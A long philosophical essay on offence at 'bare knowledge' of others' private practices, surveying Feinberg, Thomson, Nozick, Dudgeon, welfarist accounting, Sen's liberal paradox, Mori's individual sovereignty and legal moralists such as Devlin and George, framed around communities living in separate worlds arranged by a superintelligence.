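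B may answer that A should stop because the practice is wrong, not because it makes B uncomfortable. Feinberg thought this was the real complaint in cases of profound offence. But this is legal moralism, and Feinberg defines liberalism as the view that only preventing harm or offence to others is a legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition. A liberal therefore has to reject B's complaint, even if B is right that the practice is wrong.

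Feinberg also expected the distress to shrink. B's members feel bad because they believe A's practice is wrong. He argued that a practice is not truly wrongful if it violates nobody's rights, and that B's members would lose the belief sustaining their distress once they recognised this. Their moral fervour should then, in the words Brubaker quotes, "seep out like air through a punctured inner tube."

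This seems too hopeful. The argument would work if B had imagined a victim, for example if B thought that A forced people to take part and then learned that they were all volunteers. But many people think it evil to mutilate a corpse even if the dead man left no relatives and no instructions, and Feinberg himself later allowed that there might be evils that wrong nobody. People who believe in such evils can agree that nobody's rights are at stake and still be as upset as before, because their objection was never about rights.

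### Distress that depends on a belief

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Thomson (1990) distinguishes two kinds of distress. She calls embarrassment, grief and moral indignation belief-mediated because they depend on what a person believes, unlike pain, nausea and dizziness. She uses "claim" to mean a right that one person has against another, which a large enough benefit can override. She holds that people have a claim not to be caused distress such as nausea, but generally have no claim against belief-mediated distress, however intense. She does not attribute this difference to severity, since she thinks everyone dislikes humiliation and grief far more than a minor pain.

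She explains this partly by saying that people bear some responsibility for feelings that rest on beliefs. She imagines flying into a rage at a man's sneeze because she thinks he is trying to give her cancer, or feeling profound grief when someone mentions three bits of lint on her carpet. In neither case has the other person infringed a claim of hers. But if her dentist starts drilling before the novocaine works, it is not up to her whether it hurts.

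These feelings are irrational, and B's may not be, so Thomson adds a case in which the distress is reasonable. A judge calls a lawyer to the bench and pinches his nose because she thinks he is a lovely young man. She has infringed his claim that people keep their hands off him, and he also feels insulted. If the insult infringed a further claim, a judge who had to pinch one of two lawyers' noses ought to choose the lawyer who had steeled himself against insults, even if the pinch itself were slightly worse. Thomson thinks that can hardly be right. She also thinks that smashing the last of her grandmother's teacups would be no less serious if she had prepared herself for losing it.

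Pain is different, because if a dentist must drill one of two patients, it is obviously better to choose the one who is numb. Some people may still feel that a judge should spare the more sensitive lawyer out of kindness. Thomson can accept this, because her argument concerns what he can demand as his due. If sensitivity strengthened people's claims, a lawyer who had learned to take insults calmly would have less protection as a result. Similarly, if the rules for separate worlds depended on how upset each group was, groups would have a reason to stay upset. Simpson argues that this already happens on a smaller scale, and that regulating offence can increase it by making people more prone to take offence.

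Steeling oneself is harder to recommend when the belief is a moral one. B may think that only a callous person could hear about A's practice calmly, much as most people would think it callous to train oneself not to mind news of torture. But such calm is callous because torture is terrible for the people who suffer it. This gives B a reason to care about the practice, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to protect B from the distress of caring.

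Thomson was partly answering the American lawyer Robert Bork. In 1971 Bork criticised *Griswold v. Connecticut*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against using contraceptives. He wrote that merely knowing that people used contraceptives caused the majority of the public "anguish". He thought the case was identical to a power company's challenge to an ordinance against smoke, because in both a court had to choose between two groups' gratifications without guidance from the Constitution.

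Thomson suspects that people rather enjoy moral indignation, but she is willing to suppose that the anguish is real. Even then, in her view, smoke that makes people nauseous infringes a claim, while contraception that makes them indignant does not. Her conclusion is more modest than Mill's, since she says that indignation is a weaker ground for a ban than nausea and allows that there may be other reasons to ban an immoral practice. A person's distress can therefore count for a little even when it gives them no claim.

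### Neighbours and fellow citizens

Nozick came to the issue through a puzzle about his own theory. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he says that a kibbutz may require every member to share equally and refuse to let anyone opt out and stay, but that a nation may not do this to its citizens. He thought the difference was whether people meet face to face. Members of a small community cannot avoid what offends them, and this affects how they live in their immediate surroundings. People in a nation know that there are nonconformists but need not meet them. Nozick writes that this knowledge may rankle and make someone very unhappy, but that it does not harm them or violate their rights. He adds that a community can own its land jointly and make rules for it as an owner would, which the citizens of a nation cannot do.

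The legal scholar Barbara Fried objected in 2005 that Nozick's argument depends on people not minding what happens far away. She asked what would follow if the nightly news regularly ran features on "polygamists in Utah". She thought the whole nation might then be as offended as a village, and on Nozick's reasoning could ban polygamy. But Nozick had already granted that distant nonconformists may make people miserable, and denied that this misery gives people any right to interfere. Television might make more people miserable without changing the principle, at least while viewers can turn it off.

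Fried's objection still exposes a difficulty. If offence gives a nation no power over nonconformists, it is unclear why meeting them should give a village any. The libertarian writer Mark Friedman answers her in a blog post, *Utopia In ASU*, with the example of a silent monastery where one monk plays loud music all night and wants to discuss celebrities. The others may expel him because he makes it impossible to run the monastery for its founding purpose, whether or not he offends them. This is persuasive for monasteries, but an ordinary village with public streets has no such purpose, and most of its inhabitants never agreed to one.

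Nozick saw that streets pose a problem, and asked whether the voters of a village may forbid nudity there, or hand-holding by racially mixed couples. If they may, could they also require everybody to wear a badge certifying that they had given part of their income to the needy, because people without badges were offensive to look at? He did not see how to resolve these questions and left them open. So his distinction gives a firm answer about bare knowledge but not about confrontation.

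### *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom*

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this kind of distress in 1981. Victorian statutes still made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland, even in private and between adults, although England and Wales had changed their law in 1967 and Scotland in 1980. According to the Council of Europe's *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom*, police raided Jeffrey Dudgeon's house, took his letters and diaries, and questioned him for four and a half hours about his sex life. They returned his papers a year later, covered in annotations.

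The British government defended the law as a protection of morals and pointed to strong opposition in Northern Ireland to changing it. The court accepted that many responsible people there sincerely believed reform would damage their society's moral fabric, but it found that the law breached Dudgeon's right to respect for his private life. Members of the public might be shocked or disturbed by what other men did in private, but this alone could not justify criminal penalties when only consenting adults were involved. Northern Ireland changed its law in 1982.

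Laws about public conduct have fared better. *Harm and Offense Today* (2024) collects American rulings that uphold bans on public nudity, one of which describes the government's interest as "protecting public sensibilities". These bans fit Feinberg's approach, since passers-by can't easily avoid seeing a naked person in the street. But in *Tagami v. City of Chicago* (2017) a federal appeals court also referred to moral disapproval and traditional moral norms. Those reasons would apply just as well to nudity in private, so it is unclear whether the court was only protecting people from an unwelcome sight.

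*Dudgeon* supports the liberal view, though in a form closer to Feinberg's than to Mill's. The judges considered the moral climate, including the public's feelings, relevant but found that the law's effects on Dudgeon outweighed it. They also noted that the authorities had recently stopped enforcing the law against consenting men over 21, with no sign of damage to morals. Zekia (1981), in *Case of Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom*, dissented from the central finding. The court demanded especially serious reasons because sexual life is so intimate, and it might have asked for less if the case had been about eating meat. Even so, Dudgeon won without having to move. The people his conduct distressed lived in the same small territory, and the walls of a house were enough separation.

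### Readers who are not already liberals

In a review, Brubaker praises Feinberg's book highly but doubts the dilemma will convert anyone. Feinberg's general method was to show readers that his conclusions fit what they already believe better than the alternatives do. Someone deeply offended by incest or the desecration of a religious icon learns from the dilemma that liberals, by definition, cannot act on that feeling. Brubaker thinks such a person will find this a better reason to give up liberalism than to give up the feeling.

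This seems right as a criticism of the dilemma. B can accept the dilemma's charge that its complaint is a form of legal moralism, and Feinberg would then have to show separately that legal moralism is mistaken. Brubaker notes that Feinberg himself found slippery-slope arguments unconvincing here, such as the claim that a state with the power to forbid necrophilia could end up regulating married couples' sexual positions.

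Mill's appeal to consistency has more to offer a reader who is not a liberal. Even if B doesn't value A's liberty, B can see that a rule favouring whoever is distressed could be used against B. The appeal is strongest when B doesn't know who will be in charge. Before a superintelligence has settled the rules, a community that feels safe because it is now in the majority can't be sure it will be in the majority among all the communities that will ever exist. But a community can still reject the argument if its power is secure, or if it would sincerely accept a ban on its own practices to end A's.

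Brubaker also argues that Feinberg is inconsistent about punishment. In an earlier essay, Feinberg argued that punishment differs from a mere penalty because it expresses the community's condemnation. Preventing further crimes requires deterrence and perhaps rehabilitation, but it does not obviously require condemnation. Brubaker suggests that the condemnation serves to relieve the public's profound offence at knowing about the crime. If so, liberals who accept ordinary punishment already make people suffer partly to relieve bare-knowledge offence.

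A liberal can reply to this clever objection that the condemnation is justified by what the criminal did to the victim, and that any relief the public feels is a by-product. Brubaker partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the public's need for expression matters little compared with its judgement that the criminal deserves to suffer. That makes desert the reason for the condemnation. This may be a problem for Feinberg, whose list of permissible reasons includes only harm and offence, but it gives no support to the claim that B's feelings count in themselves.

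### When the offended are very numerous

Simester and von Hirsch criticize Feinberg's test from the opposite side, worrying that it could permit too many prohibitions. B might have billions of members, all in anguish for thousands of years. Even if each member's distress counted for little, the total could outweigh A's interest in its practice, and Feinberg would then be wrong to expect that bare-knowledge offence will be outweighed.

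They require a valid reason for objecting, which would exclude most of this distress from the weighing. Such a reason can come from a special situation. Even the orange tie is open to complaint if its wearer is shut in a submarine for three months with people who detest it. A valid reason can also come from the nature of the act. Insults are wrong because people have a claim, grounded in human dignity, against deliberately demeaning treatment. Exhibitionism is wrong because people have an interest in not being drawn into a stranger's intimate life, which the two authors describe as a kind of privacy in reverse. A couple who have noisy sex in a park draw in a man reading his newspaper nearby. A's people act behind closed doors and draw in nobody, so this requirement would defeat B's complaint however many members B had.

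B will reply that A's practice is wicked and that this is a valid reason. If any sincere moral reason were good enough, the requirement would turn the offence principle into legal moralism, which Feinberg was trying to avoid when he left reasons out. The requirement protects A only if the practice must wrong the people who take offence. Insult and exhibitionism meet that condition, and some practices in a separate world could too. If A's festival involved burning effigies of B's founders, and A made sure that B heard about it, B could complain of an insult at any distance. B's complaint would be much weaker if A kept the festival to itself but the news leaked out.

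### The widow

Feinberg made an exception. Suppose a widow learns that researchers smashed her late husband's face in an experiment. She did not see it happen, so she suffers only from knowing about it. Brubaker reports that Feinberg thought the law could support her, because the offence is personal to her as well as profound.

Bare knowledge seems to give the widow a claim, which would be a problem for the whole view, but Thomson's treatment of the teacup suggests a way out. If the widow has a claim over how people treat her husband's body, the researchers infringed it when they struck the body, and would have done so even if she had never heard about it. She suffers from the wrong through her distress, but the distress need not be what makes it a wrong. This account is tidier than Feinberg's, in which an offence has to be felt, but it leaves unexplained where her claim comes from.

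The more serious problem is that other people may say they are in her position. A believer may feel as close to a holy relic as she does to her husband's body, and a Holocaust survivor may have an equally personal reason to mind a concert of Wagner. Feinberg can answer that most profound offence is impersonal. That fits the vegetarian reasonably well, but a believer may deny that it fits him, and nobody outside his religion is well placed to judge whether he is right.

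The researchers would wrong the widow just as much if they were on another planet. Separate worlds could even produce new cases like hers. If someone filled a simulated universe with likenesses of other people's dead relatives and abused them, the surviving families would have more to complain about than a breach of general standards of decency.

### What separate worlds would add

If this view is right, A already did enough for B's feelings when it drew the curtains. Moving A to another galaxy would make life easier for both sides, but A did not owe B the move, and B's distress gave it no right to demand it. The convenience could still be large. B would stop worrying about what its teenagers might copy. A's people could do in the street what they now have to do indoors, and the question Nozick left open about public streets would be much less urgent, because people with very different standards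 would no longer share them. A's privacy would also be safer, as Dudgeon's right to a private life did not keep the police out of his house until a court enforced it.

On this view, a superintelligence also has no reason of justice to hide A's world from B. If B has no claim to be spared the knowledge, B's distress could hardly justify keeping its children ignorant of a place they might want to move to.

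All this assumes that everyone involved in A's practice can consent and does. If the practice wrongs a child, B's objection rests on that wrong rather than on anyone's feelings, so keeping the practice private does not answer it.

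## The view that the distress counts like any other cost

Utilitarians usually find it arbitrary to ignore B's distress. On their view, called welfarism, what matters is how well people's lives go, and a week of misery is bad for the person who has it whether it comes from toothache or from thinking about A. Thomson's distinction between nausea and indignation concerns what people are entitled to demand of one another, but indignation is still unpleasant. A welfarist would therefore weigh B's distress against what the practice is worth to A, and would ban the practice if the distress outweighed it.

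This view gives B no veto, since A's enjoyment counts on the same terms as B's distress. It differs from Feinberg's balancing test mainly in having no presumption in favour of liberty. A welfarist values A's liberty only so far as it makes people's lives go better.

### Paying for places one will never visit

Economists already count some benefits that come only from knowing something. In 1967 the American economist John Krutilla observed that many people are glad to know that some wilderness survives in North America, although they would be appalled at having to go there. Economists call this benefit existence value, and they estimate it by asking people what they would pay. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The answers implied a total of about $2.8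 billion, although most of these households would never visit the area.

If knowing that a forest exists can be worth money to someone, knowing that a practice does not exist presumably can be too. An economist who counts the first value needs a reason to ignore the second. Unlike a forest, A's people have preferences, and they very much want to carry on. But this difference is only a reason to count A's interests as well as B's, which a welfarist already does.

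A better reason for caution is that such sums are hard to measure. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. They seem to have been expressing general sympathy for birds, and B's members might likewise name the same sum whether A had a thousand inhabitants or a billion. The sums may also include preferences that involve no distress.

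### Moralisms

In 1972, the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed brought complaints like B's into the economics of law by treating them as external costs, meaning costs that a transaction imposes on third parties. They called them "moralisms". In their example, Taney wants to sell himself into slavery to Chase. Marshall is a sensitive man, and seeing slaves makes him unhappy, so the sale would make him worse off, much as if Taney sold a polluter the land next door.

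Marshall could offer Taney money not to sell. In practice many people share Marshall's unhappiness, each would rather let the others pay, and organising them all would cost too much. With pollution, the state can solve this problem by estimating the damage and charging the polluter for it. Calabresi and Melamed thought it could not do the same with a moralism, because nobody has an acceptably objective way to put a price on one. The state must therefore either ignore Marshall's unhappiness or, if it judges the unhappiness great enough, forbid the sale.

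They do not think the distress is always great enough to justify a restriction. People may buy whatever books they like, however unhappy this makes the neighbours. One suggested explanation is that other people's books harm the neighbours less than losing the freedom to choose would harm the readers. Another is that the neighbours fear they would do worse in the long run under a different rule. This second explanation resembles Mill's appeal to consistency, except that it rests on the neighbours' own interests.

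This account's claim about measurement matters most for A and B because it explains why the law must either fully permit or fully ban a practice. If a superintelligence could measure distress accurately, it could charge A for what B suffers, making compensation possible.

### A thousand residents and a million outsiders

To illustrate the weighing, suppose that A has 1,000 residents who each gain 100 units of wellbeing from the practice, while a million outsiders each lose 0.2 units by knowing about it. Suppose also that separation halves the outsiders' distress, perhaps because they hear about A less often.

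| | Outsiders | Loss to each | Total loss | Total gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 1 million | 0.2 | 200,000 | 100,000 | −100,000 |
| Separation | 1 million | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Separation, ten times the audience | 10 million | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | −900,000 |

Without separation, a welfarist would ban the practice. With separation, the gains and losses are exactly equal, so any further fall in the distress would make the practice worth keeping. But if ten million people hear about A, the case for a ban is much stronger than it was when everybody lived together. Separation would then have to cut each outsider's loss by 95 per cent, to 0.01 units, to save the practice. In general, the practice is worth keeping only if the average loss to an outsider is smaller than the total gain divided by the number of outsiders.

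The result depends heavily on how many people are on each side. If A filled its new world with 100,000 residents who enjoyed the practice as much as the first thousand did, they would gain 10 million units, which would outweigh even the larger audience's distress unless the outsiders minded the growth. Both communities would then have a reason to multiply. In a universe with room for trillions of people, population size would be a strange way to decide whether A may keep its customs.

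Many people will also object that each resident stands to lose five hundred times as much as each outsider. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him at once would mean interrupting a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thought that the station should rescue Jones however many viewers there were, because none of them would lose anything comparable. On this reasoning, mild distress could never add up to a case against A. The reasoning would not apply if each outsider were in real anguish, as some of Feinberg's vegetarians would say they are.

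A welfarist who cares only about feelings should also prefer preventing or removing B's distress to imposing a ban. A ban would bring everyone in the example to zero, since the residents would lose their gains and the outsiders their distress. If the outsiders instead took a pill that removed the distress, or never heard about A, the residents would keep their 100,000 units and nobody would lose anything. B's members could reasonably object that their complaint was about A, not about their own feelings.

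### The prude and the lewd

Welfarists who count preferences instead of feelings avoid this result, since a pill would not give B what it wants. But the economist Amartya Sen found that counting nosy preferences at all creates a difficulty, even if nobody adds up gains and losses. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he held that society should leave people free to sleep on their backs or their bellies, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to mind. He showed that this very weak kind of liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to rank one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it.

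The example, which Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, retells, involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it herself in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads;
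- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads.

Society now tries to rank the three outcomes:

1. Prude should decide whether she reads the book or nobody does, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd should decide whether he reads it or nobody does, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society ranks it higher too.

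According to Econlib, the ranking is now circular, so society ranks another outcome above whichever one it chooses. Sen proved more generally that if people may have any preferences, no method of combining them can always obey the Pareto principle and also give at least two people the final say over one private choice each.

Parikh notes that Prude and Lewd can't both have the book. Suppose a superintelligence gives each of them a planet and a copy, so that they no longer have to compete for it. Prude still minds Lewd's reading the book more than she would mind reading it herself, and Lewd would still give up his own copy if that meant Prude had to read hers. If each is free to choose, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer that Prude read and Lewd didn't, so liberty still conflicts with the Pareto principle. Distance doesn't change this, because what Lewd does on his planet is part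 of the state of affairs that Prude is ranking.

In Parikh's model, each person has their own world, and the world as a whole is the combination of these. People can safely have complete freedom over their own worlds if each person's utility depends only on their own world. A superintelligence can build the separate worlds, but this doesn't guarantee that people will care only about their own.

Sen's result threatens A less than it may seem, because with two parties the paradox arises only if each cares how the other lives. If A cares only about its own life, freedom already gives A its favourite outcome, so there is no alternative that both would prefer. The paradox returns if A would enjoy seeing B's members take part in the practice, as a missionary community might. Sen thought liberty might ultimately depend less on any rule for combining preferences than on people learning to respect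 each other's private choices. Other writers would let Prude and Lewd trade their rights away.

### Leaving out external preferences

Many welfarists would rather exclude nosy preferences from the calculation from the start. The economist John Harsanyi, who helped give utilitarianism a mathematical basis, came to this position in stages. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers often cite his 1955 theorem as a reason to align AI with everyone's combined preferences. Under the theorem's conditions, the AI would have to maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who might turn out to be anybody should treat each possibility as equally likely. The theorem allows the sum to include one person's wishes about how another lives.

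In 1977 Harsanyi proposed leaving sadistic, envious, resentful and malicious wishes out of the utilitarian calculation. Utilitarianism, as he understood it, rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This covers Lewd's case, at least in part, but not B's, because B need not bear A any malice. Harsanyi later decided to exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.

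The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against counting people's preferences about what others should get. He imagined a town that must choose between a theatre and a swimming pool. Some citizens who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes, and others because they think the theatre immoral. Dworkin argued that if the town counts the admirers' votes, it counts the swimmers' interest twice, once for the swimmers and once for their supporters. If it counts the moralists' votes, theatregoers lose because other people despise how they live. He thought utilitarians break their promise to count everyone equally when they let some citizens' contempt reduce what others get.

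Hart replied in 1979 that counting external preferences is not double counting. The swimmer and the admirer each have one preference, and a town that ignores the admirer has failed to count him. He seems right about the arithmetic. Dworkin's argument from equality is stronger, but it applies best to people who think others matter less, such as racists. B may regard A's people as equals who are doing something wrong. A town that ignores every external preference must also ignore people's concern for their children and for the poor.

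Economists have also made the double-counting objection to existence value. Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that an analysis that includes one person's concern for what another consumes counts the same consumption twice. Someone could therefore treat the forest and the practice consistently by excluding both the forest's existence value and the distress at the practice. Those who want the billions for Alaska but not the ban on A still need to explain why they treat the two differently.

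How much the exclusion matters depends on people's preferences. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, compares the Pareto principle with Mill's more permissive rule, which lets a group do as it likes unless it damages the interests of outsiders. Mere disapproval does not count as damage. Green proves that the two coincide under certain conditions, one of which he calls nonpaternalism. A nonpaternalistic person accepts any change that everyone else likes at least as much as the status quo, provided that it doesn't damage his own interests. B does not meet this condition, because it objects to A's practice even when the practice suits everyone in A and separation protects B's interests.

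### Individual sovereignty

The Chicago economist Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, derives the exclusion from a principle about liberty called individual sovereignty. If two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. For example, if the only question is whether a man in A sleeps on his back, society must follow his preference, even if his choice would distress everyone in B.

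Mori splits each person's utility into a part that depends on what happens to them and a part that depends on what happens to others. This requires an assumption, that people don't care how their own fortunes happen to be correlated with other people's. He also assumes that society handles risk consistently, by maximising expected utility. Given these assumptions, sovereignty holds only if society maximises

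*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* covers only what happens to that person, and each weight *w* is positive. The reason is fairly intuitive. If B's opinion of A's life entered the total anywhere, it could tip a choice in which only A's life was at stake. What people think about others can therefore affect nothing except the weights.

In the invented example, if the 0.2 units are the outsiders' opinion of how A's residents live, they don't count, and the practice goes ahead however many outsiders there are. But Mori allows people's experiences of a policy to count among the things that happen to them, and B could say that its distress is such an experience. A's practice would then change what happens to B's members, so the choice would no longer concern A alone, and their distress would count in the sum as a headache would. Sovereignty would exclude only the rest of B's objection.

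Separation also matters because it lets sovereignty apply to more choices. Mori considers three people who must live in three houses. Nobody can move without making somebody else move, so no two arrangements differ in only one person's house, and sovereignty never applies. With a fourth, empty house, people can move one at a time, and sovereignty applies in full. Separate worlds are like a large supply of empty houses. While A and B share a territory, almost anything A does changes something for B, but once they live apart, many choices concern only one of them.

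Sovereignty rules out B's meddling, but it also means that society must sometimes refuse what everybody wants, even an act of generosity. In one of Mori's examples, one person cares equally about all three members of a society. The other two care as much about that person as about themselves, but only an eighth as much about each other. Mori's preferred way of setting a person's weight is to take the geometric mean of the weights that everyone gives them. This gives the first person a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of ½ each. Suppose that the first person can give up 1.1 units so that the others gain 1 each. All three are in favour, including the donor, but the weighted total falls by 0.1, so society must refuse the transfer.

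Mori also worries that the weights would carry people's prejudices into the total. His averaging method assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else and accepts each person's own view of what is good for them. B doesn't meet that assumption, but any method that takes weights from people's attitudes carries the same risk. If a million outsiders thought little of A's residents, a superintelligence using such a method might give those residents a low weight when it divided up the galaxies. B couldn't have the practice stopped, but its hostility might leave A with a smaller world. Mori suggests that courts and constitutions exist partly to protect people from the effects of such prejudice.

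He contrasts his result with one from 2026 by Eden and Piacquadio. They assume that society becomes better off whenever anyone's full utility rises, including the part that concerns other people. They find that people's views about how everyone should fare then determine almost everything, and what people want for themselves hardly matters. Together, the two results leave little room for a compromise in which B's opinion of A's life counts for something but not too much.

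### Distress that grows when the law protects it

All these calculations assume that the outsiders' distress stays fixed at 0.2 units. Simpson gives reasons to think it would rise if the law took it into account. He distinguishes raw offence, the immediate jolt of an unpleasant sight or smell, from processed offence, which lasts because the person has judged the conduct intolerable. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals may feel much the same jolt whether his clothes slipped on a sports field or he exposed himself to her on purpose, but she is likely to stay troubled only if he did it on purpose.

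The judgements that turn raw offence into processed offence vary widely between societies, and Simpson argues that law helps to shape them. When a state treats offence as a ground for restricting conduct, it tells people that their feelings deserve special concern, which encourages sincere indignation at things they might otherwise have shrugged off. Laws against noise probably don't have this effect, since a piercing noise is unpleasant more or less everywhere. Bare-knowledge offence should be especially open to this influence, because all of it is processed.

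In the invented example, a ban spares outsiders 200,000 units of distress. If it also encouraged each outsider to feel an extra 0.05 units of distress about each of five other communities' practices, it would create 250,000 units of new distress. A welfarist could then agree with Hart that the law should ignore such distress, simply because ignoring it leaves people less distressed. Separate worlds would give outsiders many more than five practices to object to, and Simpson thinks the problem is worst where different groups take offence at different things.

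He offers no data for any of this and admits that the facts could prove him wrong. A law might also prevent more offence than it causes. And it isn't always bad for a law to strengthen people's sense of grievance. Simpson thinks that laws against sexual harassment do this and are no worse for it, because harassment seriously wrongs its victims. B will say that A's practice is wrong too, and welfarists can't settle whether it is by measuring B's distress.

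If moral distress does people good, as Waldron takes Mill to have believed, some of it may not count as a cost. Simpson replies that there is no reason to expect the benefits always to outweigh the costs, which seems right. The benefits may be especially small across a great distance. A neighbour in A can argue back, and B may learn from the argument, but a world that sends out no visitors or broadcasts can upset B without ever giving it a reason to reconsider.

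### How far to separate

A welfarist would decide how far apart A and B should live the same way they decide everything else, by weighing the distress that each increase in distance prevents against the burdens it imposes. Moving A across a border might prevent a great deal of distress and be well worth it, but moving A from one distant galaxy to another would probably prevent none, because B's members would feel the same wherever A lived.

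On this view, B's distress counts in principle at any distance. It may become too small to be worth measuring, and for most practices that might be good enough. But A's way of life would be insecure, since a documentary about it could raise the average distress in B, and population growth could multiply the total. Even if A's people moved to another galaxy and the calculation clearly favoured them, it could turn against them a century later because B's population had grown.

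## The view that the objection is moral and distance irrelevant

Many of B's members would say that these calculations measure the wrong thing, because they are asking for people in A to stop doing something wrong, not for relief from their own distress. Suppose a man hears his neighbour beating a child and calls the police, who offer him earplugs. The earplugs would relieve his distress, but he would rightly think the police had misunderstood him. He would think the same if they moved the neighbour and the child to another town. On this view, a superintelligence that responds to B's complaint by moving A to another galaxy makes the same mistake.

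Distance can limit what B knows about the practice and what B can do about it. But it is hard to see how distance could make the practice less wrong, since a beating hurts a child just as much ten million light years away. A can't rely on Hart's argument here either, because Hart attacked a right to protection from distress, and these objectors claim no such right.

People who hold this view fall into two groups. Some object for the sake of victims, as British abolitionists did when they campaigned for enslaved people in colonies that most abolitionists never saw. Others are legal moralists, who would object even if there were no victim. Liberals accept the first group's principle and disagree only about who counts as a victim, but they have traditionally rejected legal moralism altogether.

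### Devlin and George

In 1957 Lord Wolfenden's committee recommended that Britain decriminalise private sex between men. Devlin attacked its reasoning in a lecture two years later, arguing that the law must protect "the community of ideas, political and moral, without which people cannot live together" (quoted in Murphy, *Legal Moralism and Liberalism*). *Taking Law Seriously* (Cane, 2006) sets out the two arguments Hart found in this: that a society may enforce its morality to prevent its own collapse, and that it may do so to preserve its distinctive way of life. Hart replied that Devlin had no real evidence for the first, and that the second could justify enforcing any values that enough people held.

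Neither argument gives B a reason to interfere with a separate world. A's people don't belong to B's society, so they can't cause it to disintegrate, and B can preserve its own way of life whatever A's people do. News of A might tempt some of B's members, but that would be a reason to restrict the news rather than the practice itself.

Devlin's reasoning may even favour A. As Murphy reads him, a society holds together because its members share moral beliefs, however irrational. If A's society is organised around the practice, A could use the same argument to silence its own dissenters. Devlin did expect moralities to change, and Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, describes how reformers might change them by openly breaking the law and going to jail until the law changes. But if a superintelligence offers free passage to other worlds, the people in A most likely to do this may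 leave instead, so the practice could last much longer.

The American philosopher Robert George makes a different case in *Making Men Moral* (1993). He belongs to the natural law tradition, which holds that reason can identify basic human goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, and can see that some acts are incompatible with them. A critical essay by Glod, in *Legal Moralism in Tension with Justice*, lists four things that George thinks laws against vice can do:

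- stop people from corrupting themselves further by acting on bad choices;
- prevent bad examples that others would copy;
- preserve the "moral ecology", meaning the surroundings in which people form their characters;
- teach people what is right and wrong.

Separation already achieves most of this for B's own members, but everything on the list applies to A's members too. If the practice corrupts people, it corrupts them in another galaxy as much as on B's street, and their neighbours there will copy them. George's grounds, unlike Devlin's, therefore still apply after separation. It is less clear that they entitle B to act, because George thinks a political community exists to help its own members pursue the basic goods, and A's people are not members of B.

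George also wouldn't want a superintelligence to remove every temptation. He believes people can achieve some goods only by choosing not to do something wrong, and he considers servility and mindless obedience vices.

Legal moralists also accept many practical reasons for leaving vice alone. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought the law should not punish ingratitude, because the charge was too vague to prove and investigating it would cost too much. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that banning prostitution raises its price and so attracts organised crime. A superintelligence could weaken most of these reasons, since it could investigate cheaply and leave no room for a black market. A moralist who now tolerates a lot of vice because enforcement is clumsy might then tolerate very little, held back mainly by concern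 for liberty and privacy.

### What Feinberg conceded

Legal moralism requires that some evils give nobody a grievance. Feinberg called these free-floating evils. His possible examples include incest between a mother and her adult son who use contraception, secret mistreatment of a corpse, squashing beetles in the wild for no reason, and gladiatorial contests between volunteers. He doubted that any example would convince everybody.

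Feinberg had two grounds for his 1987 view that the criminal law should leave free-floating evils alone, and he did not separate them very clearly. One is that the law should enforce only "grievance morality", the part of morality that protects people's rights, which gives free-floating evils no weight at all. The other, which comes near the end of the essay, gives them some weight but holds that an evil without an aggrieved victim is unlikely ever to be serious enough to outweigh the loss of freedom to commit it.

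A year later, in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, the last of his four volumes on the criminal law, Feinberg conceded that the need to prevent an evil is always relevant to whether the law should prohibit something. He distinguished bold liberalism from cautious liberalism. Bold liberals treat harm and offence to others as the only good reasons for a criminal prohibition. Cautious liberals say that these are the best reasons, and the only ones that frequently outweigh the case for liberty. The cautious version leaves room for free-floating evils to justify a prohibition in rare cases, though Feinberg did not concede that they normally do.

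This matters for B because a cautious liberal can't dismiss its complaint merely by showing that it is a form of legal moralism, as Feinberg's dilemma was meant to do. The liberal has to argue that the evil is too slight to justify the loss of liberty. Moving A further away doesn't make the evil slighter, but it may strengthen the case for liberty, since people who have crossed space to build a world around a practice would lose a great deal from a ban.

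### Whether it is B's business

Liberals also reply that B may be right about the practice and still have no authority to stop it. Duff, a legal moralist, gives the clearest account of the difference between being right and having authority in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*. Moore thinks that every moral wrong is in principle a candidate for punishment, while Duff thinks that only public wrongs are, meaning wrongs that belong to the life citizens share.

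Duff distinguishes "something should be done" from "we should do something". To get from the first to the second, people have to claim that the matter is their business, which others may dispute. He imagines deploring his students' taste for tabloid newspapers. Even if they would be better off reading something else, he would have to show that improving their reading is part of a university's purpose before concluding that the university should restrict what the campus shop sells. B would likewise have to show that A's conduct falls within some enterprise the two communities share.

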